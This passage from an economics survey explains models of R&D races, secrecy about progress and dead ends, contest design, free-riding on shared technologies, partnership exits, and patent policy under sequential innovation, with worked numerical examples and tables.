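In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, each researcher has one idea and improves it steadily. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), two firms each have an invention that improves in random jumps hidden from the other firm. Each firm pays a running cost and can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. The improvements belong to the firm that makes them, unlike the concealed improvements to a shared technology covered in the next section.

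In equilibrium, a firm patents once the value of its invention passes a threshold that falls over time. At the start the rival has nothing, so a firm can wait. Later, a rival that has not patented must still be below the threshold, but it is likely to be closer to it the longer it has been working. In the long run, a firm acts as if any further improvement would make its rival patent.

In one example, improvements come once a year on average and add an average of 1 to an invention's value. Research costs 0.6 a year, the interest rate is 10%, and the loser gets nothing. A firm without a rival would keep going until its invention was worth 4. In a race, the formulas give a threshold of 0.63 at the start and 0.36 in the long run. If the sizes of the improvements follow an exponential distribution, a firm would keep 47% of first improvements secret to build on them if they came at the start of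 the race, but only 30% if they came much later.

If each firm could see the other's progress, the race would end sooner on average. A firm worried about its rival would patent at a lower value, the rival would anticipate this, and the value at which firms patent would collapse at once instead of falling gradually. Secrecy delays disclosure, as in Kim and Poggi's model, but here the delay can help the firms. When one firm's patent does not affect what the other loses, the firms patent too early to maximize their joint profit even with secrecy, but secrecy brings them closer to the best date.

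Stronger patents can also delay disclosure. They raise the value of patenting today's invention, but also the value of waiting to improve it. If the patent holder in the example earned twice as much, the long-run threshold would rise from 0.36 to 0.64, because the running cost would matter less. When developing the patented invention is the main expense, stronger patents instead bring earlier disclosure.

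Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that growing industrial espionage may help explain why American patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s. They offer this explanation in addition to the legal changes that favoured patent holders in the same period.

### Hidden dead ends

Firms also hide failures. In the Polymath Project, Timothy Gowers invited mathematicians to work on an open problem on his blog, and 27 of them solved it in 37 days, partly because nobody had to repeat a false start that someone else had already posted. Competing firms do not share their false starts this way, and Akcigit and Liu explain why in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (working paper 2013, journal publication 2016).

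Two firms begin on a risky line of research that leads either to a valuable drug or to a dead end. Results arrive at the same rate in both cases. Successes are public, but a firm that hits a dead end says nothing and moves to a safer project with a smaller prize, where it would rather not have company. Its rival sees only silence, which could mean that the firm has no result yet or that it has found a dead end. If λ is the firm's rate and q the initial belief that the line is good, the rival's belief after t years of silence is

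q/(1 + (1 − q)λt)

In an example that Akcigit and Liu base on pharmaceutical industry figures, the risky drug is worth 1.4 billion dollars and the safe one 87 million. Both firms initially believe the risky line has a one in six chance of success, and the stronger firm gets results at a rate of 0.065 a month. After three years of silence, the weaker firm's belief has fallen to 6%. The expected value of a result on the risky line is then 79 million dollars, less than on the safe line, so the weaker firm switches. The stronger firm learns less from its slower rival's silence and stays on the risky line until it has a result of its own.

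| Per successful risky drug | Dead ends secret | Dead ends shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm-years of risky research | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Research cost (million dollars) | 499 | 382 |

Secrecy causes two kinds of loss. Firms keep exploring a line that their rival knows is hopeless, and the weaker firm sometimes abandons a line on which nobody has failed. The first loss is far larger in the example. Together they reduce total value by about 12%, even if the safe project would make a profit of only one dollar. A firm would gain nothing from hiding a dead end if the safe project made no profit, but any profit makes hiding strictly better, and the waste on the risky line doesn't depend on how small that profit is.

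A small payment could therefore persuade firms to disclose their dead ends. Akcigit and Liu describe a scheme in which a firm that reports a dead end receives money from its rival through a mediator. If the safe project earns $1 million, payments of $0.5 million to the weaker firm and $0.2 million to the stronger one recover $19.6 million. The firms can't easily sell the information to each other directly, because a buyer who has checked it no longer needs to pay for it. Akcigit and Liu do not offer the scheme as a practical proposal, since it requires proof that a line of research has failed and the right payments depend on details of the model.

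### Organisers who decide what to reveal

In a prize contest, an organiser can decide whether contestants learn of each other's successes. Halac and colleagues ask how to maximize the chance of one success with a fixed prize when the goal may be impossible, using Netflix's contest for a better recommendation algorithm as one example. They find that hiding successes and sharing the prize among those who succeed often works better than announcing the first success and giving the winner the whole prize. Either change alone is harmful, because hiding successes makes contestants fear that the prize has already gone, and sharing the prize reduces the reward for winning.

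With the parameters of the running example from the winner-takes-all race (λ = 0.2, W = 20, c = 1, a prior of 0.5 and no discounting), two contestants in the public contest stop after 2.7 years, as the two firms did in that race, because the failures of both count as evidence against the project.

Now suppose the organiser says nothing until a final date and then divides the prize equally among all who have succeeded. A contestant learns only from personal failures, so the belief falls half as fast. After 3.5 years without success, the belief is still one third. A contestant who succeeded then could expect three quarters of the prize, because the other has an even chance of having succeeded too. The expected gain from another unit of work is 1/3 × 0.2 × 15 = 1, which equals its cost, so the contestant stops.

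The effect of the design on the chance that the contestants achieve a feasible goal depends on the prior and the prize:

| Prior | Prize | Public, winner takes all | Hidden, equal shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20 | 67% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 92% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 17% | 11% |

In the last row the contestants are confident but the prize barely covers their costs, so the loss from sharing outweighs the gain from hiding bad news. The hidden contest also wastes work. In the first row, if the goal is feasible, both contestants succeed a quarter of the time, but the organiser needs only one success and the contestants bear the cost of the second. Partners who hide a success near a deadline similarly keep each other working.

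The best design in a broad class combines a public winner-takes-all race with hidden equal sharing. Columbia Business School quotes Halac as saying that hidden equal sharing "prevents contestants from becoming pessimistic too soon". A contest can begin as a public winner-takes-all race and switch to hidden equal sharing at a date fixed in advance. The less likely success is, the earlier the switch should come.

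This analysis concerns a single breakthrough. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir (2019), considers contests in which competitors progress gradually towards an innovation that may not be feasible. As in Choi's model, news of a first breakthrough makes the other competitors more optimistic about the project but also shows them that they are behind.

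What the organiser discloses, and when, therefore affects the chance of success and how long it takes. Bimpikis and his colleagues show that organisers can use intermediate awards to disclose progress. An award for the first stage pays for early work, and when somebody collects it, the other contestants learn that the stage is possible.

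## Effort and the stock of progress

Work that has not yet led to a discovery can still add to a laboratory's stock of progress z, for example by training staff or ruling out approaches. A belief that a project is feasible is also a kind of stock, since it sums up past trials. But knowledge can change effort even when everyone knows the project is feasible and there is no deadline.

### Knowledge that belongs to one firm

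In Doraszelski's race between two firms, a firm's hazard rate is λa + γz^ψ, where the second term is the contribution of past work. The stock z changes at a rate of a − δz, with δ as the share of knowledge that disappears each year. Each firm chooses its effort in the light of both stocks, according to the rule

c′(a) = λ(W − V) + ∂V/∂z

The term λ(W − V) is the expected gain from winning at once, which was the only motive for effort in the basic race. The term ∂V/∂z is how much one more unit of knowledge adds to the value of the firm's position in the race.

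A simplified version shows how a stock of progress affects the motive to win immediately. It uses the basic race with W = 1, L = 0, r = 0.1 and a cost of a²/2, and assumes that past work gives each firm a fixed extra hazard rate at no cost.

| Extra hazard rate of A and B | Effort of A | Effort of B | Yearly spending of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
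| 0.5 and 0 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

In the last row, A's place in the race is worth 0.47 and B's is worth 0.25. A therefore gains less than B from winning today instead of continuing the race, so it works less, but it still wins 58% of the time.

In the full model the stocks change over time and knowledge has a value of its own. The equations have no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved them numerically for 1,458 parameter combinations. In half of them the hazard rate is linear in the stock (ψ = 1), and in all of these the firm that is behind spends more than the leader, so the gap narrows. He attributes this to what he calls the pure knowledge effect, in which a firm with a large stock can spend less because its past work still gives it chances of success.

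These results are patterns in computed examples, not theorems. Doraszelski excluded about 3% of the combinations because their solutions were too inaccurate. He excluded another group, fewer than 1%, because they contradicted some of the results, and he attributed those contradictions to numerical errors.

In a race with several stages, the leader usually works harder because the follower's next success only lets it catch up. In Doraszelski's race, one success wins the whole prize for either firm, and knowledge only makes that success likely to come sooner.

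He gives the example of Transmeta, which in 2000 launched a processor that was compatible with Intel's but used less power. Intel promised to match it in the first half of 2001 with a version of its Pentium III, and announced further technologies meant to put Intel ahead a year or two later.

Even when the follower works harder, the leader is still more likely to win. In one linear example, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge that both firms would hold in the long run, and the follower starts with none. The follower has a 14% chance of winning if the race ends almost at once, and a 28% chance over the whole race. Its spending falls as the race goes on, even though it is building up its knowledge from zero.

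### When the leader works harder or the follower gives way

If ψ = 2, knowledge has increasing returns (each addition helps more than the last), so a firm that already knows something has more reason to learn than a beginner. In Doraszelski's example with increasing returns, each firm's stock tends towards 0.54. A leader that starts with half that amount at first spends more than a follower that starts with nothing, but once their stocks add up to 0.64, the follower always spends more.

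The follower spends more than the leader at every pair of stocks in only 13% of all combinations with increasing returns, but the gap between the firms closes at every pair in 68% of them. A follower can catch up while spending less because forgetting reduces a large stock by more than a small one.

A firm may respond to a rival's growing knowledge by working harder or by easing off. As in the basic race, a stronger rival lowers V and so raises the gain from winning at once. But a stronger rival also leaves the firm less time to benefit from knowledge it acquires today. The first effect outweighs the second once the firm's own stock of knowledge is large enough. Doraszelski explains that such a firm expects the race to end soon, whoever wins, so it will need to spend heavily only briefly.

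In his main linear example, a firm works harder when its rival's stock grows, provided its own stock is above about 0.22 plus a fifth of its rival's. A firm with a stock of 0.3 therefore works harder when a rival at 0.4 makes progress, even though it is behind. If only past work brings success (λ = 0), only the leader ever works harder in response to a rival's progress. With a prize ten times as large, both firms always work harder when the other's stock grows, and with a prize a tenth as large they always work less.

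In a race with several stages, rivalry is usually fiercest when the firms are level. The table above shows a small exception, where the two firms together spend 0.42 a year when one holds all the knowledge and 0.40 when they hold equal amounts. Doraszelski also finds in all his linear cases that, for a given total of knowledge, the firms spend most when their stocks are as unequal as possible, because a firm with no knowledge raises its spending by more than its well-informed rival cuts back. In 74% of cases with increasing returns, they spend most when they are level.

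The results also depend on the assumption that past and current work add together in the hazard rate. Under this assumption, a firm with a large enough stock of knowledge could stop working and still expect to win. If old knowledge helped only researchers who were still active, a leader would have more reason to keep working. Doraszelski expects that this would move the race back towards one in which leaders pull further ahead.

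### A technology that everybody improves and uses

Competing firms may also build on a shared stock of progress. Steelmakers, semiconductor firms and biotechnology companies have all exchanged improvements, and charities copy each other's successful programmes. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2024) studies people who improve a technology while earning money from it. Someone who spends a share *a* of their time improving it has only 1 − *a* left for using it.

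Suppose n people share a technology of quality z. Each earns (1 − a)z and finds improvements at rate λa. Improvements vary randomly in size, and everybody can use them at once. People see each improvement and who found it, but not how hard anyone is working. As the technology improves, research costs more because it takes time away from a more profitable activity.

Curello shows that if everybody follows the same rule, effort depends only on the current stock of progress, not on the rest of the group's history. Colleagues could not, for instance, sustain an agreement to stop work if nobody had found anything for a year. Once the technology is good enough, nobody will do research whatever has happened before, so there is no cooperation left to withdraw. Just below that point, most improvements would end research, so the threat of withdrawing cooperation doesn't work there either. The same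 reasoning applies to each lower level of quality.

If people could watch each other's effort as it happened, threats could work, as they did for the oil companies. Equilibria in which people follow different rules can also do better. But nobody in any equilibrium works beyond the point at which a person working alone would stop.

### Solving an example

In a numerical example, ten people share the technology, λ = 4, and improvement sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Time is in units that make r equal to 1. If interest is 10% a year, one unit is ten years, and a full-time researcher finds an improvement every two and a half years on average.

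Research stops at z = 4, where full-time research costs 4 in lost income and finds improvements at a rate of 4, each of which raises the researcher's own income by 1 on average. Above 4, the lost income exceeds the expected gain. If the ten researchers acted together, they would count the gain to all of them and continue until z = 40.

Below 4, write D for the average amount by which an improvement raises a person's payoff V. If everybody makes the same effort, the asset equation becomes

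V = (1 − a)z + 10λaD

Suppose that effort is neither zero nor at its maximum. A person must then be indifferent between research and use, so the expected gain from a unit of research equals the income it costs:

λD = z

Putting this into the asset equation gives V = z + 9az, or

a = (V − z)/(9z)

The oil companies' effort in the symmetric equilibrium followed the same kind of formula, for the same reason.

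It remains to find V. Let E be the average payoff just after an improvement, so that E = V + D = V + z/4. Exponential sizes are memoryless, like exponential waiting times. An improvement from z either ends within a tiny step dz, with probability dz, or passes it and is then as good as a new improvement that starts from z + dz. This gives

E(z) = V(z)dz + (1 − dz)E(z + dz)

so E rises with the stock at a rate of E − V, which is z/4. But since E = V + z/4, it also rises at a rate of V′ + 1/4. Setting the two equal gives V′ = z/4 − 1/4, and therefore

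V = z²/8 − z/4 + 3

The constant is 3 because V must equal 4 at z = 4, where everybody earns 4 and nobody does research any more. These formulas hold for z between about 0.3 and 4. Below that, everybody does research full time.

| Stock | Effort of each | Years until the next improvement | Value to each | Value to each if all cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 2.94 | 15.2 |
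| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.92 | 15.2 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.2 | 2.88 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 4.5 | 3.00 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 18 | 3.38 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 0 | never | 4.00 | 16.6 |

### Why a small improvement can hurt everybody

If an improvement raises the stock from 0.3 to 1, the technology becomes more than three times as profitable to use. But everybody cuts their research by almost four fifths, so the next improvement takes nearly five times as long to arrive. Each person's payoff falls from 2.94 to 2.88, including that of the person who found the improvement. The payoff of somebody working alone would rise from 1.91 to 2.20, because they have no colleagues to discourage.

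The loss comes from free-riding over time. Each person would like the others to continue research, but any improvement makes the others want to spend more time using the technology. With a stock of 0.3, an improvement leaves everybody better off only if it raises the stock above 1.7, and about three quarters of improvements are too small to do that. An improvement still raises each person's payoff by 0.075 on average, because the rare large ones more than make up for the smaller ones.

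If all improvements were the same size, none could do harm, because people do research only when an improvement raises their payoff on average. Curello also proves that no improvement does harm if the cost of research does not rise with the quality of the technology. Harm therefore requires both random sizes and a conflict between using the technology and improving it. It also does not occur in a version where progress is continuous instead of coming in jumps.

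Improvements do harm more often when they are rarer and groups are larger. The value of a place in the group falls as the stock grows, as long as more than λ improvements are still expected before research ends. In the example, 5 − z improvements are still expected, so the value falls until z reaches 1. If λ is below 1 and the group is large enough, every improvement except the last does harm. A group with few chances to progress stops working hard after a little progress, and then waits a long time for more.

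A group that makes the first breakthrough can therefore end up behind. If two separate groups of ten both have a stock of 0.3 and one moves up to 1, the other still works almost full time, so it has an 82% chance of making the next improvement. Half of the improvements it might make are large enough to put it in the lead.

Curello connects the result with research on charities that found past successes can make an organisation complacent. He also cites work on industries where firms shared their inventions at first, then moved to private research once the technology became profitable. These observations fit the model, but they do not show that such improvements made anybody worse off. Showing that would require knowing how fast the technology would otherwise have advanced.

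### Throwing improvements away

Someone who finds an improvement that would make them worse off would rather not announce it, so Curello lets people secretly discard what they find. In the equilibrium where everyone follows the same rule, an improvement changes everyone's payoff by the same amount, so finders discard exactly the improvements that would also hurt the others.

In the example with a stock of 0.4, his equations imply that people keep only improvements that raise the stock above about 2.0, and so discard four out of five. Each person's payoff nevertheless rises from 2.92 to 3.00, and effort rises from 0.70 to 0.72, because research is more attractive when a disappointing result can't leave people worse off.

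Curello proves that at any stock, the freedom to discard improvements never lowers effort or payoffs, and that it raises payoffs whenever some improvements would have been harmful. In large groups where a few rare improvements account for most of the progress, this freedom can do better than every equilibrium in which people have to announce everything, including those in which they follow different rules from one another. A group that could enforce cooperation would keep every improvement. In the example, full cooperation would be worth 15.2 to each person, so the gain from discarding is small compared with the loss from free-riding.

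### Hiding improvements and building on them

People could also keep a small improvement secret and develop it further. In an earlier version of *Incentives for Collective Innovation*, Curello (2023) gives each person a private stock of progress that colleagues can't see. Everybody earns money from the public technology, and a private stock becomes useful only when its owner announces it.

Announcing each improvement immediately is then no longer an equilibrium at any stock of progress where people would do research. This is true even when no improvement is harmful, because a person who hides an improvement can add the next one to it while the others keep working.

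Curello constructs an equilibrium in which each person hides their progress until their private stock reaches a cutoff, and then announces all of it. The cutoff may change over time, but it always lies between the stock at which one person alone would stop and the stock at which a cooperating group would stop, which are 4 and 40 in the example above. The announcement takes the public stock past 4, so all research ends that day. Because the cutoff can fall, someone may announce old progress without having found anything new.

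The first public breakthrough is therefore also the last, and everybody gains from it. Before it, effort follows a different pattern from the one in the table. Private progress brings a person closer to the cutoff but does not make research more costly, because they still earn only what the old public technology brings. So they work harder the more they have found.

Secrecy also wastes work. If one person has privately reached a stock of 3 when a colleague announces 6, everybody moves to 6 and the private progress becomes worthless. Curello finds that the equilibrium with secrecy can still be better for everyone than requiring people to announce their progress, if the group is large and the sizes of improvements vary enough.

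The equilibrium relies on a questionable threat. If somebody announces a smaller improvement than expected, colleagues assume that this person is hiding a much larger one, and they stop working. But somebody who had a large improvement would do better to announce all of it, so colleagues have little reason to suspect that anything is hidden.

### Projects with a finish line

A shared technology earns money at every stage of its development, while a bridge or a new drug earns nothing until it is complete. When a project has a fixed endpoint like this, progress makes people work harder instead of less hard.

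Suppose that each member of a team of n receives W when the project is finished, that a unit of effort adds one unit of progress, and that effort costs each member a²/2 a year. Everybody sees the progress so far. A member works until the marginal cost equals the value of another unit of progress, so a = V′. The asset equation is

rV = naV′ − a²/2 = (n − ½)a²

and so

a = √(rV/(n − ½))

As the finish comes closer, V rises towards W, and effort rises with it. With W = 100 and r = 0.1, two teams of different sizes behave as follows:

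| Work still needed | Effort of each of 2 | Effort of each of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.92 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 2.58 | 1.03 |

A member of the larger team works harder than a member of the smaller one only while the project is far from finished. The two-person team would never begin a project that needed 80 units of work. Early on, one member's progress encourages the others because it brings closer the time when everyone works hard, and this matters more in a large team. Near the end, progress can encourage little further effort, and the temptation to leave the remaining work to colleagues is strongest. That temptation grows with the number of colleagues.

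People can free-ride on their colleagues in both kinds of project, but they respond to progress in opposite ways because the money comes at different times. In Curello's model, an early success leads colleagues to spend more time on the income they already have, which makes each person reluctant to contribute. In a project with a finish line, an early success leads colleagues to work more, which gives each person an extra reason to contribute.

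In the projects that Külpmann studies, the total effort needed for a breakthrough is unknown, and team members share a belief about how large it might be. That belief determines how past work affects the chance of success. If any amount between 0 and 10 units is equally likely, the first unit of work has a 10% chance of finishing the project. After five units without success, the next has a 20% chance. If the team instead believes that the required effort follows an exponential distribution, the chance stays the same no matter how much work has been done, as in the basic race.

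### Leaving instead of slowing down

A person who no longer wants to improve a shared technology may have to leave the group rather than reduce their effort. *Collective Progress*, by Doruk Cetemen, Can Urgun and Leeat Yariv, studies people who search together, with each discovery building on earlier ones. Each person can stop for good at any time and keep benefiting from the best discovery made by then. When one person leaves, the search becomes less rewarding for those who remain, and some may leave too, so people quit in waves.

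As in the shared technology above, search costs more as the group makes progress. But discoveries in this model can be arbitrarily small, and the stock moves without jumps. Curello gives this as the reason that progress always makes people better off here, without the harmful improvements that occur in his own model.

Good news can do harm in a partnership whose members can leave. *Strategic exits in stochastic partnerships* (Xu, 2026) studies two people who run a project together, such as start-up founders. The project's income fluctuates randomly for outside reasons, and the partners' effort does not affect it. Each partner incurs a cost while taking part, and either can leave permanently. A founder who leaves may keep some shares and continue to benefit as long as the other stays.

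Xu finds that a more profitable project can be worse for both partners, and calls this the curse of profitability. When income is low, neither partner leaves, because the other would give up too and the project would end. When income is somewhat higher, the remaining partner would continue alone for a time, so each tries to leave before the other.

For example, let each partner earn the same fluctuating income and pay a cost of 1 a year. Suppose that a partner who leaves keeps 95% of their income and pays nothing, while the one who stays earns as much as before but has to pay 4 a year. With interest at 10% and an income that has no trend and a yearly volatility of about 32%, Xu's formulas give these values:

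| Yearly income of each | Value to each in equilibrium | Value to each if neither would leave alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 6.7 |
| 1.8 | 0.37 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 11.3 |

A partner left alone closes the project when income falls to 2. Just above that level, both partners try to leave, one succeeds, and the other is likely to close the project soon afterwards. At an income of 1.5 neither would leave, but each expects a rise to 2 to end the partnership, so even cooperation is worth little there. A much larger rise helps, because the remaining partner would then keep the project going longer.

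The curse occurs only when a partner who leaves keeps enough of the benefits and the partners depend on each other to a moderate degree. If running the project alone is very hard, no partner is willing to leave. If it is easy, the partners gain little from staying together at low incomes, so they have nothing to lose when income rises.

In Curello's model, progress does harm by making research more costly. The partners' costs do not change with profitability, and the harm comes from their confidence that someone else will continue the work.

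Xu shows that both partners can do better if one of them commits not to leave first. The other may still leave once the project is profitable enough, as serial entrepreneurs often do when a start-up has begun to succeed. But neither partner has to rush to leave before the other, and the partner who makes the commitment gains more from this than they lose by giving up the right to leave first.

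## Repeated innovation: each prize is a place in the next race

A two-stage race ends when somebody completes the last stage and keeps the prize, but many industries have no last stage. A company with the best vaccine earns its profit only until another company makes a better one. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this process creative destruction. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a theory of economic growth on it in 1992, and shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for that work.

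### What a temporary lead is worth

The incumbent is the firm that made the latest innovation. Suppose that it earns a profit π each year and does no research itself, while its challengers work on the next innovation. If we again measure total effort A by the hazard rate it produces, the asset equation is rW = π − AW, and so

W = π/(r + A)

An incumbent discounts its profit at the interest rate plus the hazard of the next innovation. With π = 1 and r = 0.05, its position is worth 20 if nobody ever displaces it, 10 if the displacement hazard is 0.05 a year, and 4 if the hazard is 0.20.

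That hazard depends on effort in the next race, so effort now depends on what firms expect to happen after the next breakthrough. Suppose that firms enter until the last unit of effort just covers its cost, and that researchers become more expensive as firms hire more of them, so that a unit of effort costs 66.7A. If firms expect a hazard of 0.05 in the next race, their effort produces a hazard of 0.15 today. If they expect 0.20, it produces 0.06. Only a hazard of 0.10 can stay constant from race to race, and at that rate incumbents keep their position for ten years on average.

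Now suppose the next breakthrough will also halve the cost of all later research. Later races will then run at a hazard of 0.15, so today's winner can expect a position worth 5 instead of 6.7. This lower prize alone reduces effort in the current race from 0.10 to 0.075, and effort then doubles to 0.15 after the breakthrough.

The winner's gain can be larger or smaller than society's, because it includes the profit that the previous incumbent loses but excludes the value of improvements that others build on the winner's work. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate that the second effect is larger and that R&D returns about twice as much to society as to the firms that pay for it.

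Faster displacement can also change what firms work on. In Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci's *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), artificial intelligence makes it easier for firms to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but can lead to radical innovations. It also speeds up rivals, which shortens the monopoly that rewards such innovations. Under some conditions, firms pursue more radical innovations as they automate more research tasks, but beyond a point they return to incremental work.

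### Why an incumbent may work less than its challengers

The incumbent in the first example has no reason to do research. A challenger that wins gains a position worth W, but the incumbent already holds one. Kenneth Arrow described this weaker incentive in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect because an incumbent's new profit partly replaces its old one.

Suppose that customers buy 12 − p units of a product a year at price p, and that each unit costs 8 to make. A monopolist charges 10 and earns 4 a year. A patent on a better process would be worth these amounts:

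| Yearly gain from holding the patent | Unit cost falls to 6 | Unit cost falls to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monopolist, if nobody else could get the patent | 5 | 21 |
| New firm | 8 | 25 |
| Monopolist, if a new firm would otherwise get it | 9 | 25 |

With a cost of 6, a monopolist would charge 9 and earn 9 a year. A new firm can't charge more than 8, because a firm using the old process would undercut it, so it earns 8. With a cost of 2, even a monopolist would charge only 7, which is too low for the old process to compete. Arrow called an innovation of this size drastic. In both cases the new firm gains more than a monopolist that nobody threatens, because that monopolist gives up its old profit of 4.

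Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the monopolist may lose its old profit. If a new firm gets the patent, the monopolist earns nothing, so the patent is worth 9 to the monopolist and only 8 to the new firm. In their model, whoever spends most on research is certain to get the patent, as in an auction. The monopolist therefore outspends the new firm and keeps its monopoly. If the innovation is drastic, both would spend the same.

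Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that firms can sell patents. In the example, a new firm with the patent could sell it to the monopolist, because together they earn 9 under a monopoly but only 8 if they compete. If they split the extra 1 equally, winning is worth 8.5 to each firm, so the one that is better at research wins.

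### When the winner is uncertain

In 1983, Reinganum replaced the auction with a race in which effort only raises the chance of winning. Let W and V be the incumbent's values after winning and during the race, and W′ and V′ the challenger's. The usual rule gives c′(a) = W − V for the incumbent and c′(b) = W′ − V′ for the challenger. The incumbent therefore works harder exactly when

W − W′ > V − V′

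The left side is the extra profit from keeping a monopoly. The right side is the incumbent's advantage while the race lasts, which comes mainly from its old profit. For a drastic innovation the left side is zero, so the incumbent works less.

The next table applies this rule to the product above, for a single innovation and a 10% interest rate. Effort a costs 500a² per year where research is expensive and 50a² where it is cheap.

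| Unit cost falls from 8 to | Incumbent, expensive research | Challenger, expensive research | Incumbent, cheap research | Challenger, cheap research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.242 | 0.162 |
| 6 | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.584 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.187 | 1.686 | 1.695 |

When research is expensive, the challenger will probably take a long time to succeed, so the incumbent can expect to keep its old profit for years and is in less of a hurry. When research is cheap, the incumbent will soon lose that profit anyway, so it cares mainly about whether it or the challenger gets the patent. It then works harder for small improvements, where competition with the old process would destroy much of the profit if the challenger won. Gilbert reports examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as a potential entrant.

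Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, concluded from her model that lasting monopolies are much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggests. But the two efforts differ little in most rows above, so the incumbent still wins almost half the time. Her result is stronger when there are many challengers. In Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (1985), innovations follow one another, each winner gets the whole market, and a challenger soon replaces each incumbent.

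The incumbent can regain the advantage if it commits to its research spending before others enter. Etro finds in *Innovation by Leaders* that the replacement effect then disappears as long as entry is free. Outsiders enter until they expect no profit, so if the incumbent adds effort, outsiders' total effort falls by the same amount and the next innovation arrives no sooner. The extra effort therefore raises the incumbent's chance of winning without shortening the life of its old profit.

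### When a follower has to draw level first

In these models, a challenger's success puts it straight into the lead. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) instead studies industries with two firms, in which the follower must catch up before a further success can put it in the lead. Both firms earn profits throughout, and the race never ends.

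In their simplest case, the lead can't exceed one step, so a leader does no research. Let G be the yearly profit that a firm gains by moving from level to ahead. Effort costs βa²/2, and the follower also catches up at a rate h without any effort, by imitation. Subtracting the asset equation of a level firm from that of a leader gives the effort of each firm when they are level:

a²/2 + (r + h)a = G/β

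Imitation acts like a higher interest rate because it shortens the lead. The follower's own effort doesn't affect the value of taking the lead. With this cost function, the leader's expected loss from that effort equals a level firm's expected loss from its rival's effort.

For example, suppose a leader earns 1 a year, two firms that are level earn 1/3 each, and a follower earns nothing, with β = 10 and r = 0.05.

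| Imitation rate h | Effort of each when level | Follower's effort | Share of time level | New leads per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 22% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 44% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 89% | 0.11 |

Firms work hardest when they are level, because a success then frees them from direct competition. The last column shows the number of breakthroughs that advance the industry's best technology, excluding those that only catch up. Some imitation raises this number even though it lowers everyone's effort, because it brings the firms level more often, and both then try to move ahead. But with too much imitation, a lead is worth almost nothing.

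Fiercer price competition has two similar effects. If it reduced the profit of level firms from 1/3 to zero, their effort without imitation would rise from 0.32 to 0.40, because they would gain more by pulling ahead. The follower's effort would fall from 0.18 to 0.15, because drawing level would no longer bring immediate profit. The industry would then be level less often, and new leads would be slightly rarer.

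Aghion and colleagues calculate that more competition slows overall growth only when innovations are much larger than American data on growth and R&D suggest, and that it otherwise speeds growth up. They also find that competition is more likely to slow growth if catching up with the leader becomes harder as the gap widens.

### Dividing the reward between two innovations

When a second innovation builds on the first, a rule has to determine how much of its profit goes to the first innovator. Green and Scotchmer (1995), in *On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation*, note that improvements by other firms can reduce the original inventor's profit. A broader first patent or an agreement between the firms can restore some of it.

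Suppose the first innovation is worth 2 on its own and makes possible a second worth 20. The interest rate is 5%, and in each race firms enter until the cost of a unit of effort, 40A, equals the winner's reward. When a firm earns the second reward, the first innovator receives a share of it.

| Share paid to the first innovator | Effort in the first race | Effort in the second race | Average years until both succeed |
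| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 22 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 0.38 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 7.9 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.13 | 11.1 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.05 | 24 |

If the first innovator gets no share, hardly anybody works on the first innovation. A larger share moves effort from the second race to the first, until the second race becomes so slow that the first innovator would rather have a smaller share sooner. With a 90% share, effort is lower in both races than with a 75% share.

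Green and Scotchmer conclude that a policy generally can't transfer all the profit to the first innovator, so patents should last longer when different firms make the successive innovations than when one firm makes them all. Vincenzo Denicolò's 2000 article on two-stage patent races studies the case considered here, in which firms compete for both innovations.

Courts also influence the split through the damages that a follow-on innovator pays for infringing the first patent. They can base damages on the patent holder's lost profit or on the infringer's gain. *An optimal rule for patent damages under sequential innovation* (Chen and Sappington, 2018) shows that a mixture of the two, plus a fixed payment between the firms, can sometimes bring both innovators' efforts to the level best for society.

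### When imitation helps the inventor

Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, ask whether inventors need such protection at all when each innovation builds on the last. Their examples include spreadsheets, where Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc and Microsoft Excel built on Lotus. They assume that firms pursue different lines of research, so two firms are more likely than one to find the next step.

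For illustration, let each step be worth 10 and each firm's attempt cost 1 and succeed with probability 0.6. One firm alone then succeeds with probability 0.6, and at least one of two firms with probability 0.84. Research ends when nobody finds the next step. A firm that keeps imitators out expects

(0.6 × 10 − 1)/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5

If an imitator joins in and the two firms split the revenue from every step, each expects

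(0.84 × 5 − 1)/(1 − 0.84) = 20

With only one step to find, the inventor would expect 5 alone and 3.2 with an imitator. Over a long sequence, the larger number of steps more than makes up for the smaller share. This depends on each attempt having a good chance of success. If that chance were 0.2, the inventor would expect 1.25 with or without an imitator.
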